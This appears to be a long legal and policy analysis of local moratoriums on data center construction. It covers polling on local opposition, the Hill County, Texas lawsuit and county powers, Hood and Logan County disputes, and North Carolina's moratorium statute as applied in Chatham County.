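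Officials stop applications while they prepare new rules so that developers cannot rush to qualify under the old code. The Greater Edwards Aquifer Alliance, a central Texas groundwater protection group, and Public Citizen, a national consumer advocacy group, raised this problem in San Antonio in a 2026 letter, *Proposed Unified Development Code (UDC) Amendments*. They asked the city to hold back plats, the maps that divide land into lots, until new rules took effect, and asked the local utilities not to sign service agreements in the meantime.

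The AI Now Institute advises that a moratorium should last at least 180 days, so that officials can notify residents and hear from them. Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* advises governments to show why they need the pause and to set a clear end date. It adds that state statutes often cap moratoriums at one year, and that governments can reduce their legal risk by exempting pending applications and hardship cases. In practice, moratoriums vary widely in length. Ypsilanti, Michigan, adopted a 60-day emergency moratorium in March 2026, while Harvey County, Kansas, adopted one in January 2026 that runs through the end of 2028.

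Developers can reply that officials do not need to stop everything to write rules. Loudoun County rewrote its code without a moratorium, and Mason, Michigan, finished in less than five weeks. About a third of the texts in Bommarito's collection contain no promise of a study. The need for time is therefore a good argument for a short pause with a work plan, but a poor one for Harvey County's pause of nearly three years or for repeated extensions like DeKalb County's. Nor does it justify applying a moratorium to a developer that filed before anyone proposed new rules, since that developer was not rushing to beat them.

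### A say before approval

Kai Sage, a McMinnville resident who campaigned against the project there, told Tennessee Lookout that developers expect little resistance in small towns because "a lot of people don't know what's going on." If a zoning code classifies data centers as warehouses, as Aurora's did, staff can approve one before most residents have heard of it.

The Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit legal group, calls zoning one of the best tools communities have, and sometimes the only one. The center's *Getting It Right* recommends combining better ordinances with public involvement in individual proposals. In San Antonio, the aquifer alliance and Public Citizen asked for specific use permits, with each public hearing held after working hours in the council district where the developer plans to build. Developers would also have to submit plans for water, energy and noise.

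In a Morning Consult survey of 2,202 registered voters on July 17–19, 77% were concerned about data center agreements "negotiated without public input," and the same share were concerned about higher electricity bills, according to ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026). ARI advocates stronger rules for AI. The survey asked about a list of possible harms, which probably produced more concern than an open question would have.

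Developers answer that elected officials adopted the existing code in public, so a company that buys land under it should not then need its neighbors' permission. Written standards can also protect residents without a vote. DeKalb County's new rules, for example, allow some data centers by right but require every applicant to submit noise, water and energy studies. The developers' argument is weaker where the code never mentioned data centers, because no elected body there had publicly decided to allow them.

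### Evidence on noise, water and bills

Noise is neighbors' most local complaint. The groups in San Antonio want limits of 50 decibels by day and 45 at night, measured at residential property lines. Sound from a single source falls by about six decibels each time the distance doubles. Equipment that produces 80 decibels (the middle of Bommarito's unsourced range) at 50 feet would therefore produce about 60 at 500 feet, the setback that San Antonio first proposed. It would produce about 52 at 1,320 feet, which the groups suggest near the most sensitive sites, and about 46 at 2,640 feet, which Nashville's new rules require between large data centers and homes.

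These figures are only illustrative. A campus's many machines would add to the noise, while walls and acoustic barriers would reduce it. The figures still support residents who say that 500 feet is too close for equipment without barriers, but they don't justify a countywide ban, since a large rural county may have sites more than half a mile from any house.

The evidence on water is mixed. By the International Energy Agency's estimate, a 100-megawatt data center would use as much water as roughly 1,800 households, assuming each uses 300 gallons a day. Findings by Virginia's auditors suggest that the typical data center is not the problem, but the exceptions can matter a great deal to a small water system. Developers reply that closed-loop cooling recycles the same water, and GPB reported that a data center in Ellenwood, Georgia, uses this method. It can reduce water use sharply but often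 uses more electricity. A town can find out which kind of facility it is getting by requiring a water plan before approval.

The effect on electricity bills is the weakest argument for a local moratorium. The AI Now Institute itself points out that a new data center can raise bills throughout a utility's service region, often across state lines. A town that refuses one gains little protection if the next town accepts it. It is also unclear whether data centers raise bills everywhere, since the national price data and the projection by Virginia's auditors suggest opposite effects.

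Many voters seem to expect more than a moratorium can deliver. In Third Way's *Do Americans Believe Banning Data Centers Will Lower Electricity Prices?*, 48% said that a temporary ban on new data centers would lower electricity prices. Stopping new facilities might prevent an increase, but it would not remove the demand from existing ones. Friedman (2026) reported in *Most NJ voters want temporary halt to building data centers, poll finds* that the director of a New Jersey poll said voters "rightly or wrongly" blamed data centers for their higher bills.

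States can address utility bills more directly. A 2026 Tennessee law makes the owners of data centers that need at least 50 megawatts pay for the infrastructure upgrades they require. The McMinnville project was half that size and was to run on natural gas and diesel generators. On-site power, which developers often present as a benefit, can expose neighbors to engine noise and exhaust. The Tennessee law also lets data centers generate their own power without state or local oversight. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI faces two lawsuits alleging air pollution and near-constant noise from its data centers and gas turbines.

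### What the polls show

Most national polls find that Americans oppose data centers near their homes, but the size of the majority depends on the question. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported Gallup's finding that 71% of adults opposed one in their area and 48% were strongly opposed. One law firm's figure of 70% probably comes from this poll. Gallup's question mentioned AI and offered no neutral answer.

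The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports on a survey that let respondents choose neither support nor opposition. It found only 49% opposed at about the same time. By summer, 61% were opposed, 14% were in support and 25% chose neither. The University of Virginia National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* used wording close to Gallup's and found 65% opposed.

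The rise in opposition to local data centers is clearer than its exact level. When Heatmap Pro asked the same question four times in a year, opposition rose from 42% in August 2025 to 51% in February 2026, about 70% in May and about 75% in August, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). In Politico's *Poll* (2026), it rose from 28% in January to 50% in October. The most recent result, in Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, came after the midterm elections.

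One poll, from Milltown Partners, which advises AI labs, found slightly more support than opposition to having a data center near respondents' homes, with 38% in support, according to Axios' *Seattle data center ban mirrors wider AI backlash* (2026). But 49% of respondents also supported a moratorium on new construction, and only 16% opposed it.

| Poll | Date (2026) | Respondents | Question | Opposed |
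|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March 2–18 | U.S. adults | A data center in your area to support AI | 71% |
| National Security Institute | June | About 3,200 adults | A new data center in your local area to support AI | 65% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 adult citizens | New data centers in your area, with a neutral answer | 61% |
| Milltown Partners | Reported July 23 | Nearly 7,000 Americans | A data center near your home | 34% |
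| Heatmap Pro | August 8–13 | 2,045 registered voters | A new data center near where you live | About 75% |
| Politico | October | Americans | Data centers within three miles of your home | 50% |
| Rasmussen Reports | Reported November 23 | Voters | Local data center construction | 57% |

Opposition is also strong in rural areas, where many developers want to build. A University of Texas poll of 1,200 registered voters found that a majority of Texans, and nearly two-thirds of rural residents, opposed data centers in their community, according to Insurance Journal's *New Poll Shows Majority of Texans Oppose Data Center Construction* (2026).

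More information may not win people over to data centers, though supporters can answer that much of this opposition comes from people with little experience of them. Only 8% of opponents live near one, according to Fortune's *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (2026), and CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) found that most Americans feel they do not know a lot about them. But in Pew Research Center's *Views of data centers’ impact are more negative* (2026), 67% of those who had heard a lot about data centers said they were mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little.

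People who oppose data centers may be objecting to AI rather than to the building. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which University of Virginia researchers compared data centers with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. The researchers concluded that people judged the other facilities on their own merits, but judged the whole AI industry when they considered a data center.

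Other evidence suggests that opposition stems from data centers' local effects. Half the opponents in a Gallup follow-up mentioned the use of resources, and the Annenberg survey found opposition almost as high among heavy AI users (60%) as among people who never used it (64%). Views of AI also barely changed while opposition to data centers rose by 12 points. Whether residents object to local effects or to AI itself matters for the lawsuits because a town can regulate noise and land use, but zoning gives it no general power over the AI industry.

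### A pause, conditions or a permanent ban

Most local measures are pauses while officials write standards, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026). Some supporters want more than a pause. Sage's main goal is to keep data centers out of McMinnville and the surrounding county, but she told Tennessee Lookout that an outright ban "wouldn't hold up in court." She favors codes that would make the area less attractive to developers.

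The AI Now Institute gives similar advice. Its guide, *Local Interventions*, notes that Groton, Connecticut, followed a one-year moratorium with a ban on data centers larger than 12,500 square feet. Where a government cannot impose a ban, the guide recommends rejecting applications that do not meet local goals for matters such as water, energy and heat. Developers can cite such advice as evidence that a "time-out" is the first step toward exclusion. That suspicion is fair in some places, but advice from campaigners does not prove that a council intended to exclude data centers.

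Others would accept data centers on strict terms. The groups in San Antonio were "somewhat comfortable" with them in industrial zones, though they preferred case-by-case permits. They asked for noise limits, cleaner generators, and a bond to pay for removing a facility when it closes.

Polls find substantial support for all three positions, depending on the choices offered. The best evidence of support for a permanent ban comes from New Jersey, where 56% of voters would support a ban in their own town and 22% would oppose it, according to Stockton University's *Most N.J. Voters Would Support Local Data Center Bans*. WisBusiness' *Poll finds two-thirds of voters favor one-year ban on data center construction* (2026) reported that 67% of registered voters in an August Marquette University Law School poll favored a one-year ban on construction.

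When Morning Consult asked voters to choose between "clear rules" and a moratorium, 57% chose the rules and 23% the moratorium. The question treated the two as alternatives, although most moratoriums are meant to give officials time to write rules. In the same survey, 58% would let a project proceed if it disclosed its electricity use, paid for its electrical infrastructure and went through public review. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) likewise reported that support for statewide moratoriums softened when companies promised to cover electricity costs and reduce local environmental effects. Many people who support a pause would therefore probably accept a data center on the right terms.

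### Small governments and large plaintiffs

RCM Hill sued Hill County, Texas, claiming $100 million in damages. Adrian Shelley, Public Citizen's Texas director, called the suit a "bullying tactic" in the group's *Data Center Developer Uses Courts to Bully Hill County*. Shelley said that commissioners had responded to their constituents and that other counties would now have to risk either their way of life or "potentially bankrupting lawsuits."

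Litigation strains a county more than a developer, which can treat legal fees as a small part of a large project, because the county pays its lawyers from the same budget as its roads. The rule on attorney's fees in Section 1983 cases adds to the imbalance, since a county that wins can rarely recover its own. Commissioners may therefore drop a moratorium that a court might uphold because the county cannot afford the lawsuit. More small governments are likely to face this choice because about 67% of planned data centers are in rural areas, according to a Pew report cited by Tennessee Lookout, while nearly 90% of existing ones are in urban areas.

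Developers answer that a lawsuit is the ordinary way to challenge a government that exceeds its powers, and that a small budget does not excuse an unlawful rule. A demand for $100 million also does not mean a court will award that amount. Nashville persuaded a judge to dismiss DC Blox's suit in October, though Nashville's government is much larger than Hill County's and could better afford the litigation. Hill County's quick repeal could mean that the county feared the cost, doubted its legal position, or both.

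Shelley asked Texas leaders either to adopt statewide safeguards or to give local governments "more authority" to do what their residents wanted, which suggests that the legal doubt was real.

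## Whether a county has the power to stop construction

A moratorium is invalid if the government lacked the power to adopt it, even if the pause is sensible or popular. Developers have made this ultra vires claim against Chatham County, North Carolina; Urbana, Ohio; and Hill County, Texas. The Hill County case shows the argument most fully because officials there publicly debated their powers before they voted. The case settled in July 2026 without a court ruling on the claim.

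### The Hill County case

Hill County is a rural county about 55 miles south of Fort Worth. Its elected governing board is called the commissioners court, although it is not a court of law. Its members are four commissioners and a county judge, who presides. In the spring of 2026, residents were worried about a 300-acre project that Provident Data Centers, a Dallas company, had proposed in north Hillsboro. Developers did not have to tell the county their plans, but the county judge, Shane Brassell, told The Texas Tribune that he knew of at least eight planned data centers because he had heard about farmers selling their land.

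On May 12, after nearly four hours of public comment, the commissioners court voted 3–2 for a moratorium of up to 12 months. Jim Holcomb, who had proposed it, and Larry Crumpton voted yes, Scotty Hawkins and Martin Lake voted no, and Brassell broke the tie. The order covered data centers larger than 1,000 square feet, large battery storage, power generation and related infrastructure in unincorporated areas, according to The Lakelander's *Hill County passes first data center moratorium* (2026). It exempted existing projects, including a 2,000-acre data center site near Hubbard. The moratorium would end early if the commissioners adopted new infrastructure and safety standards.

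The county attorney, David Holmes, had told the members before the vote that he did not believe the county had the authority to impose a moratorium. He cited a state attorney general's opinion on solar farms, which he called "very analogous," and a letter in which state senator Paul Bettencourt denied that counties could impose moratoriums. Holmes said state law gives that power to cities but not counties, and limits cities to two moratoriums of three months each. When one member asked whether different wording would help, Holmes replied, "You can revise it however you want," but said he still saw no authority for it. Hawkins also wanted to keep data centers out, but voted no because he thought the moratorium was illegal.

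The majority knew the risk. Brassell called the vote "a shot across the bow" meant to make the state either regulate data centers or let counties do it. Holcomb hoped state leaders would see the vote as "a plea for help" rather than defiance.

RCM Hill demanded the next day that the county rescind the moratorium by May 20. When the county did not, the company sued the county and the three officials who had voted for the moratorium. It filed its *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* on May 27 in the Waco division of the federal court for the Western District of Texas. RCM Hill planned a 1,235-megawatt data center called Project Aquila, and it had a letter signed by Brassell stating that Hill County had no zoning plan and required no building permit.

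RCM Hill had relied on Brassell's letter to make an attestation required by ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid. ERCOT was preparing to study large projects together and allocate power to them in a one-time process called Batch Zero. To stay in it, a developer had to attest either that it held every discretionary approval that local governments required or that they required none. The moratorium allowed the county to grant waivers at its discretion, and the company believed this created a new approval that it did not have. RCM Hill had until July 10 to attest again, and it said that losing its place would delay the project by a year or more.

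The commissioners court voted unanimously to repeal the moratorium on June 4, 23 days after adopting it. Holcomb said that he wanted to protect residents from further liability, and Crumpton said, "We tried. Due to the liability of it, I vote yes," according to The Lakelander's *County rescinds data center moratorium* (2026). The repeal also made moot a waiver request from another company, Abbott Land Holdings, for a 270-acre project. The commissioners replaced the moratorium with a checklist of information that developers must submit.

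Hill County's repeal of its moratorium did not end RCM Hill's lawsuit. KERA News' *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements* noted that the company had argued it suffered damages as soon as the county adopted the moratorium. On June 9, Holmes said that the county had hoped for a quick dismissal but that the company had given no sign of dropping its case, according to The Lakelander's *Federal suit moves forward despite county reversal* (2026).

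In July, RCM Hill withdrew the suit, in which it had claimed $100 million, and the county agreed to pay $100,000 toward the company's attorney fees. Brassell told the television station KXXV that the money would come from a contingency fund and that residents would not lose any services. He said the case "still feels like a loss in many ways," but that it had revealed projects the county had not known about.

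Holcomb and Crumpton, two of the three commissioners who reversed their votes, both spoke about liability. Their explanations support a narrower reading of the repeal than that of K&L Gates, which thought it appeared to validate the suit. The settlement adds little support for the firm's view. The county ended the moratorium five weeks before the July 10 deadline, so RCM Hill probably already had what it most needed, and a county might pay $100,000 to end a $100 million claim that it expected to defeat. The case therefore set no precedent for other counties.

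### Where a Texas county's powers come from

RCM Hill's legal argument starts from the limited powers of Texas counties. The Texas Constitution makes counties subdivisions of the state and gives commissioners courts only the powers over county business that the constitution and statutes confer. The Texas Supreme Court held in *Canales v. Laughlin* (1948) that this is not a general authority over county business. A county therefore needs a particular constitutional or statutory provision to support whatever it does.

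A provision can grant a power expressly or by necessary implication. For the test of implied powers, RCM Hill relied on *State v. Hollins* (2020), in which the Texas Supreme Court held that the Harris County clerk could not mail unsolicited applications for mail ballots to all registered voters. The case did not involve land use, but the court restated a general rule from *Foster v. City of Waco* (1923), the Texas form of Dillon's Rule. Under that rule, an implied power must be indispensable, not merely convenient, to something the law expressly authorizes or requires. If there is a "fair, reasonable, substantial doubt" about whether a power exists, the court must decide that it does not.

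This argument relies heavily on the rule on doubt. Unclear law gives each side a chance in most disputes, but here it favors the developer, so a county cannot win merely by showing that the statutes are unclear.

Applying this test to the moratorium, RCM Hill argued that no Texas statute gives counties the power, expressly or by implication, to halt construction of data centers or anything else. Counties may manage roads, regulate the subdivision of land and protect county property, but they can do these things without stopping construction throughout the unincorporated area. According to the complaint, the moratorium cited public welfare and unspecified statutory duties but no law that authorized it. Public welfare might be reason enough for a government with a general police power, but Texas counties do not have that power. RCM Hill concluded that the moratorium was void from the start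 and that the company therefore did not have to apply for a waiver before suing.

RCM Hill also emphasized what officials said on May 12. Brassell said that the moratorium was illegal, and Holcomb said "there's no right way to do it" because it was against the law. These remarks add little to the ultra vires claim, because whether a county has a power is a question of law and officials can be wrong about it. They mattered more to the company's due process claim, in which it alleged that the officials' conduct "shocks the conscience."

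A home-rule city, unlike a county, has its own police power, as RCM Hill noted, citing *City of San Antonio v. City of Boerne* (2003). (Smaller Texas cities without home rule, called general-law cities, are limited in the same way as counties.) If a home-rule city adopted Hill County's moratorium, a court would ask whether any statute prohibited or limited it, whereas for Hill County the court would ask whether any statute allowed it. The legislature has limited city moratoriums by statute, and home-rule cities would be freer to act without those limits. Its silence about county moratoriums leaves counties with no power to impose them.

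### What opinion AC-0003 says

The opinion that Holmes cited concerned a moratorium on commercial solar projects that commissioners in Franklin County, in northeast Texas, were considering. The draft barred anyone from building or operating a large solar facility or testing a site for one, and barred county staff from acting on related applications. The county attorney, Landon Ramsay, had already advised that it exceeded the commissioners' authority, but he asked the state for its view. In *Opinion No. AC-0003* (2023), the Office of the Attorney General of Texas found no statute that specifically authorized a county moratorium on solar facilities. It then examined the road and health laws that county officials had put forward.

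The road laws give counties considerable power. Commissioners may make rules for building and maintaining public roads, regulate traffic, set load limits, and require a bond from anyone who moves overweight loads under a county permit. They also have "general control" over roads, but the Texas Supreme Court has held in the *Boerne* case that this phrase covers only matters of public travel. A solar developer must obey valid road rules like anyone else. But the office concluded that a court would probably find the moratorium invalid to the extent that it covered anything besides the use of county roads.

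The health argument depended on the meaning of "enforce" in section 121.003 of the Health and Safety Code, which lets a commissioners court "enforce any law that is reasonably necessary to protect the public health." The office took the word to mean compelling people to obey an existing law. When the legislature wanted counties to write rules as well, as it did for roads, it used the words "make and enforce." So the health statute could not support a moratorium unless the moratorium enforced an existing health law.

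Holmes was right that this reasoning also applies to data centers. Hill County gave similar reasons for its pause, including roads, drainage, groundwater and emergency response. The opinion also depends on what counties may do, not on anything specific to solar panels.

In a footnote, the office also observed that a moratorium typically suspends an existing system of licenses, permits or approvals, and that Ramsay had not said which Franklin County system this one would suspend. Hill County had the same problem because it had no zoning and issued no building permits. It could not stop processing applications, as many local governments have done, so it had to forbid construction that had not previously needed county permission. That requires more power than pausing permits.

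Still, the opinion is narrower than people often suggest, because the office considered only the road and health provisions and expressly set aside the county's other regulatory powers. Texas Association of Counties' *Can a county adopt and enforce a moratorium regarding commercial solar projects?* (2024) nevertheless answers its own question with an unqualified "No." Attorney general's opinions also do not bind courts, although Texas judges often find them persuasive. The Texas Tribune's *Texas counties don't have the power to ban solar farms* (2023) reports that Gary Smith, a lawyer for Franklin County residents who were suing to stop solar companies, said that the opinion had "no legal effect whatsoever" and that a properly drafted moratorium could still stand. Good drafting could help only by tying a moratorium more closely to a power that the county already has.

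### What Hill County could have argued

Robert Paterson, who teaches land use planning at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that Hill County was on "good grounds" because its moratorium had an end date and officials had said they needed to study risks to health and safety. Those facts would help a city defend a moratorium as reasonable, but they do not show that a county has the power to adopt one. Paterson said that this power was unclear because Texas had no good test case. Under *Foster*, that doubt would count against the county if a court found it substantial.

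The county could have used Paterson's point to argue for implied power. It has express authority over roads and drainage, and it could have said that it could not use this authority properly if dozens of heavy projects broke ground before it had written standards. The moratorium was to end early if the county adopted new standards, which fits this argument. But the county would have had to show that stopping all construction was indispensable. That is hard to show for a 12-month halt, because the county wrote its checklist in just over three weeks.

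A narrower pause would have had a better chance. An earlier attorney general's opinion, cited in AC-0003, concluded that counties may require permits for new access points onto county roads. A county could try to suspend those permits for data centers while it studied the effects of construction traffic. But it would need to explain why it still allowed other heavy trucks onto the same roads, and a site on a state highway might not need a county access permit.

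Linda Pauley, a Hillsboro resident, told KXXV that Hill County should have copied Van Zandt County, whose commissioners adopted a moratorium in February. Texas Scorecard's *Lawmakers respond to Hood County data center controversy* reports that the moratorium covered solar, wind and battery storage projects and arose from concerns about Chinese products. It is a weak precedent, and it was already three months old when Paterson said in May that Texas had no good test case.

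RCM Hill would probably have won its ultra vires claim on the statutes and cases that each side had raised by June. Delta County's attorney has since asked the attorney general's office seven questions about whether counties have any express authority to impose moratoriums on energy projects and data centers, according to the Texas Association of Counties' *AG Opinions and Requests*. An opinion on those questions could go further than the office did in 2023 and cover the powers that AC-0003 set aside.

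### Whether the checklist is on firmer ground

Residents who opposed the projects proposed the first version of Hill County's checklist. Under the checklist, a company must submit a review package before it asks the county for a subdivision approval, a road use agreement, a tax abatement or any other discretionary action. The package must cover ownership, water use, drainage, noise, air emissions and emergency plans, among other things. The company must also notify neighbors and put money in escrow to pay outside engineers to review its plans.

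Brassell told The Texas Tribune that he thought the checklist was on firmer legal ground and drew its authority from state statutes. In a proclamation passed the same day, the commissioners cited their powers over roads, drainage, floodplains and the subdivision of land. K&L Gates said it was still unclear whether the county had authority for the new process. The county probably has authority for some kinds of request but not others.

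A county has the most bargaining power when a developer wants something the county can refuse. No company is entitled to a tax abatement, so commissioners can ask for a great deal of information before granting one. Road use agreements also give them bargaining power. Under one, 3W Solar gave Hill County $50,000 in June toward improving a county road.

Subdivision approvals are harder to justify. State law controls what a county may consider when a landowner divides a tract, so a developer could object that the county may not consider studies of noise or economic effects. A developer could raise a similar objection to the escrow requirement, because the county would need a statute that allows it, expressly or by necessary implication, to compel payment.

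Some developers may also never trigger the checklist's full review. According to Brassell's letter to RCM Hill, the county required a permit for a septic system but not for a building. A developer that buys whole tracts and wants neither an abatement nor a road agreement may therefore have little to request from the commissioners. The checklist is safer than the moratorium largely because it does less. The county can use it to slow a project down and expose it to public view, but not to forbid construction.

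Commissioners have looked for other tools. They plan to hire a fire marshal and have considered adopting national fire safety standards for new development. Greg Brown, president of one of the county's emergency services districts, warned that those standards could also impose training and equipment rules that volunteer fire departments could not meet. He predicted that about five departments would close within six months. The commissioners put off the decision and began considering international model codes, which they could amend to suit the county.

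### Hood County's deadline case

Hood County, southwest of Fort Worth, considered a moratorium three months before Hill County adopted one. Its commissioners rejected the six-month proposal 3–2 in February, according to Texas Policy Research's *Is the State Sovereign?*. The Texas Tribune reported that eight hours into the meeting, the county attorney disclosed the letter from Bettencourt, who chairs the state senate's local government committee. The commissioners later rejected a moratorium a second time. By then the county attorney, the Texas Association of Counties and an outside law firm had concluded that the county could not adopt one, according to Texas Scorecard's *Hood County rejects data center moratorium*. The county also asked the attorney general to clarify its powers, according to E&E News' *North Texas county explores data center moratorium*.

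Chapter 231 of the Local Government Code gives some counties zoning powers, and residents who supported the Hood County moratorium said that subchapter K specifically empowered their county to act. Hill County apparently lacked this argument. Shelby Slawson, a state representative, called the attorney general's opinion, AC-0003, "inapplicable" to Hood County. Slawson had a point, since the opinion mentions chapter 231 only in a footnote and does not analyze it. But that does not settle whether subchapter K allows a countywide pause on data centers, and the county's own advisers thought it did not.

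National CRE Holdings and Greenland Capital sued Hood County over data center campuses called Project Red and Project Yellow, even though the county had not adopted a moratorium. State law requires counties to act on "development plans" within 30 days. The companies said that the county had missed this deadline and that their projects were therefore approved automatically.

The county replied that the companies had not submitted a development plan as the statute defines it. The definition lists documents including preliminary plats, site plans and land development applications, and the county argued that the court could not add to the list. District Judge Bryan Bufkin agreed to dismiss the case with prejudice, which prevents the companies from filing the same claims again, according to KTTZ. He granted a plea to the jurisdiction, a motion in which a defendant argues that the court has no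 power to hear the case. The companies have indicated in court filings that they will appeal.

A ruling that the 30-day deadline did not apply denies the developers automatic approval, but it does not establish that Hood County may refuse permission to build. KTTZ therefore went further than the reported reasoning when it described the order as reinforcing the county's authority to review large projects. Developers could also use the county's argument against it later. If the concept plans for the two campuses are not among the documents that the statute tells counties to approve, a developer can ask what law lets the county require approval of them at all.

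The definition also includes terms such as "general plan" and "land development application," and the appeal may depend on how broadly judges read them. The dispute matters beyond these two projects because Hood County ranks sixth among Texas counties in planned data centers, according to The Texas Tribune. Greg Harrell, chair of the county's Republican Party, said developers were taking advantage of a local preference for little regulation.

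### Logan County's invalid moratorium

In Logan County, Illinois, the problem was how the county board adopted its moratorium. The Miami company Hut 8 wanted to build a $5 billion, 500-megawatt data center on about 250 acres of farmland near the village of Latham. It had withdrawn an earlier rezoning request after officials asked for more time to inform residents. On May 19, the board voted 6–4 to stop processing data center applications for 12 months.

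Hut 8 threatened legal action in a June 16 email, saying the board had approved the moratorium improperly, according to a board member quoted in Illinois Times. Two days later, State's Attorney Bradley Hauge, the county's legal adviser, told the board in a closed meeting that the moratorium was not binding because the proposal should first have gone to the Zoning Board of Appeals for an advisory vote and then to public hearings. Hauge advised the zoning office to accept Hut 8's application, which the office deemed complete on June 29.

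Hauge's reason differs from the one Holmes gave in Hill County. Holmes told commissioners that no rewriting would help, because they lacked the power. Hauge objected that the board had skipped steps, which a board can go back and take. His conclusion was legal advice to a client, not a court ruling. The board had adopted a 60-day moratorium in February, also without an advisory vote, and Hauge did not respond when Illinois Times asked why he had not called that one invalid.

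The mistake still weakened the county's position. On the day Hauge gave his advice, the board also failed, by a 5–6 vote, to pass a zoning ordinance for data centers. The county therefore had neither a pause nor special rules in place when Hut 8 filed its application. Dale Nelson, the board's vice chair, said the ordinance would have given the county more leverage over noise, water use, setbacks and the eventual removal of the facility.

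Hut 8 also asked the village of Latham to annex and rezone the land. In late July there did not appear to be enough votes to approve the request, and the village canceled the meeting scheduled for August 3. County officials confirmed that they would not vote on the company's zoning requests in August, Illinois Times reported.

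## Whether the pause was adopted as state law requires

A government with the power to impose a moratorium can still adopt one improperly. Logan County's board did so, according to its own lawyer, when it skipped an advisory vote and public hearings. Developers who make this claim argue that the government gave too little notice, failed to explain its reasons, made the pause too long or ignored projects already under way. They do not deny that it may pause development. The outcome depends mostly on the state's statute, as suits against Chatham County, North Carolina, and Cave City, Kentucky, show.

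### What a moratorium statute requires

North Carolina's *§ 160D-107. Moratoria*, last amended in 2020, sets detailed rules for these pauses. A local government may temporarily halt any development approval that the law requires. It may not do so to write new rules for housing, but this restriction does not protect data centers.

For a pause of 60 days or less, the governing board must hold a hearing and publish a newspaper notice at least seven days beforehand, unless there is an imminent and substantial threat to public health or safety. A longer pause requires the same notice and hearing as a zoning amendment, with notices in two successive weeks, the first 10 to 25 days before the hearing.

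The ordinance itself must contain four written statements when the board adopts it:

- the problem that makes a pause necessary, the alternatives that officials considered, and why those alternatives were inadequate
- the approvals that the pause covers, and how halting them will address the problem
- an end date, and why the pause needs to last that long
- the actions that the government will take during the pause, with a schedule

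The statute sets no maximum length for a pause. A pause must be reasonable given the conditions that led to it, and it may last no longer than officials need to resolve them. Durham County chose nine months (WFDD, 2026), and the town of Cary chose 18 (Michaels and Chen, 2026). Cary will need to list more work to justify its longer pause.

A government can extend a pause only if it has taken all the reasonable and feasible steps it promised and new facts or conditions justify more time, so a council that has merely run out of time may not qualify. Charlotte's 150-day pause was due to end on November 5, and the council scheduled a hearing on an extension for October 12, according to the City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

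Projects with a valid building permit, or with a special use permit application that officials have accepted as complete, are exempt from the pause unless there is an imminent threat to public health or safety. The same exemption covers development on which the owner has already spent substantial sums in good-faith reliance on an earlier valid approval. Developers with other complete applications must wait out the pause, but they can then choose the rules in force when they applied, a right known as permit choice.

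Anyone harmed by a moratorium can ask a state court to block it, and the court must give the case priority. The local government then has to show that it followed the required procedure. (The text mentions only the requirements of "this subsection," which imposes none on the government. The phrase is probably left over from an older statute that put all the rules in one subsection.)

Other states set different conditions. Texas has a separate statute for its cities, with shorter time limits. In California, a county that adopts an interim zoning ordinance must find a current and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare, and wanting time to study its rules is not enough by itself. Imperial County reversed its approval of a data center of nearly one million square feet, imposed a 45-day freeze and later extended it through June 2027 to study its land-use rules. The developer, Imperial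 Valley Computer Manufacturing, sued the county in June, separately from its federal suit against the city of Imperial. At a hearing, a judge was skeptical of the county's justification, according to Trellis' *California Judge Skeptical of County's Data Center Freeze*.

Minnesota law lets a city adopt an interim ordinance, generally for up to a year, while it studies new rules. Eagan Capital, a data center owner, sued the city of Eagan on June 15 over a one-year moratorium, alleging that the city had no authority to adopt it, according to MPR News' *Lawsuit filed against city of Eagan over one-year data center moratorium* (2026). Because state law expressly allows such pauses, the claim is hard to win unless the city failed to meet the law's conditions.

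### How Chatham County adopted its pause

ECO TIP West owns more than 400 acres in the Moncure Megasite, an area of Chatham County zoned for heavy industry. It plans to build a roughly 750-megawatt data center there that would include cryptocurrency mining. In October 2025, Duke Energy, the electric utility, asked for proof that the zoning allowed the project. According to ECO TIP West's *Complaint* (2026), the county's planning director confirmed in writing on October 30 that the company could build by right because public water and sewer were available.

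On January 20, 2026, the county commissioners added a moratorium to their agenda at the start of a regular meeting. They set a public hearing for February 11, the earliest date that satisfied the notice rules and suited all of them. When they asked about legal risks, the county manager said there were no active applications or projects that a pause could affect. ECO TIP West says he had known about its project since October.

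At the hearing, twelve people spoke for the moratorium, four spoke against it, and three took no position. The company's manager and its lawyer argued that the project was exempt. The commissioners then unanimously adopted a pause of up to 12 months without discussing the exemption. Chatham County says on its website that the pause gives staff time to study best practices, possible effects and suitable standards, including those for noise, air pollution and water pollution.

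### ECO TIP West's objections

The company sued in Chatham County Superior Court on April 23. It alleges that commissioners planned the pause in private with opponents of data centers, but it does not claim that the notice of the February hearing was defective. Its main procedural objections are to the text of the ordinance.

ECO TIP West is probably right about alternatives. The statute requires the county to identify the options it considered and explain why they were inadequate, but the ordinance states only, in one sentence, that the county looked for alternatives and found none. One obvious option was to require a special use permit for data centers without pausing them first, much as Loudoun County, Virginia, did.

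The stated problem is easier to defend. The ordinance cites data centers' heavy use of electricity and water, and ECO TIP West replies that the county has no authority over either. But a county can plan around the limits of a water system it does not run. The UNC School of Government's *Hit the Pause Button* suggests that the statute allows a general moratorium where a community lacks the water and sewer capacity for growth. This argument is harder for Chatham County to make because the local water provider had confirmed in writing that it could serve the site. Noise would have been a safer reason, because a county can control it through zoning. Staff listed noise on a slide at the hearing, but the slide is not part of the ordinance.

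The pause is long but defensible. Staff allowed four months for study and six to eight months to amend the zoning code, or ten to twelve in all. The company says an amendment takes less than 90 days, which would reduce the total to about seven months. The county manager originally suggested a pause of six to eight months, so the county would need to explain what the extra time was for.

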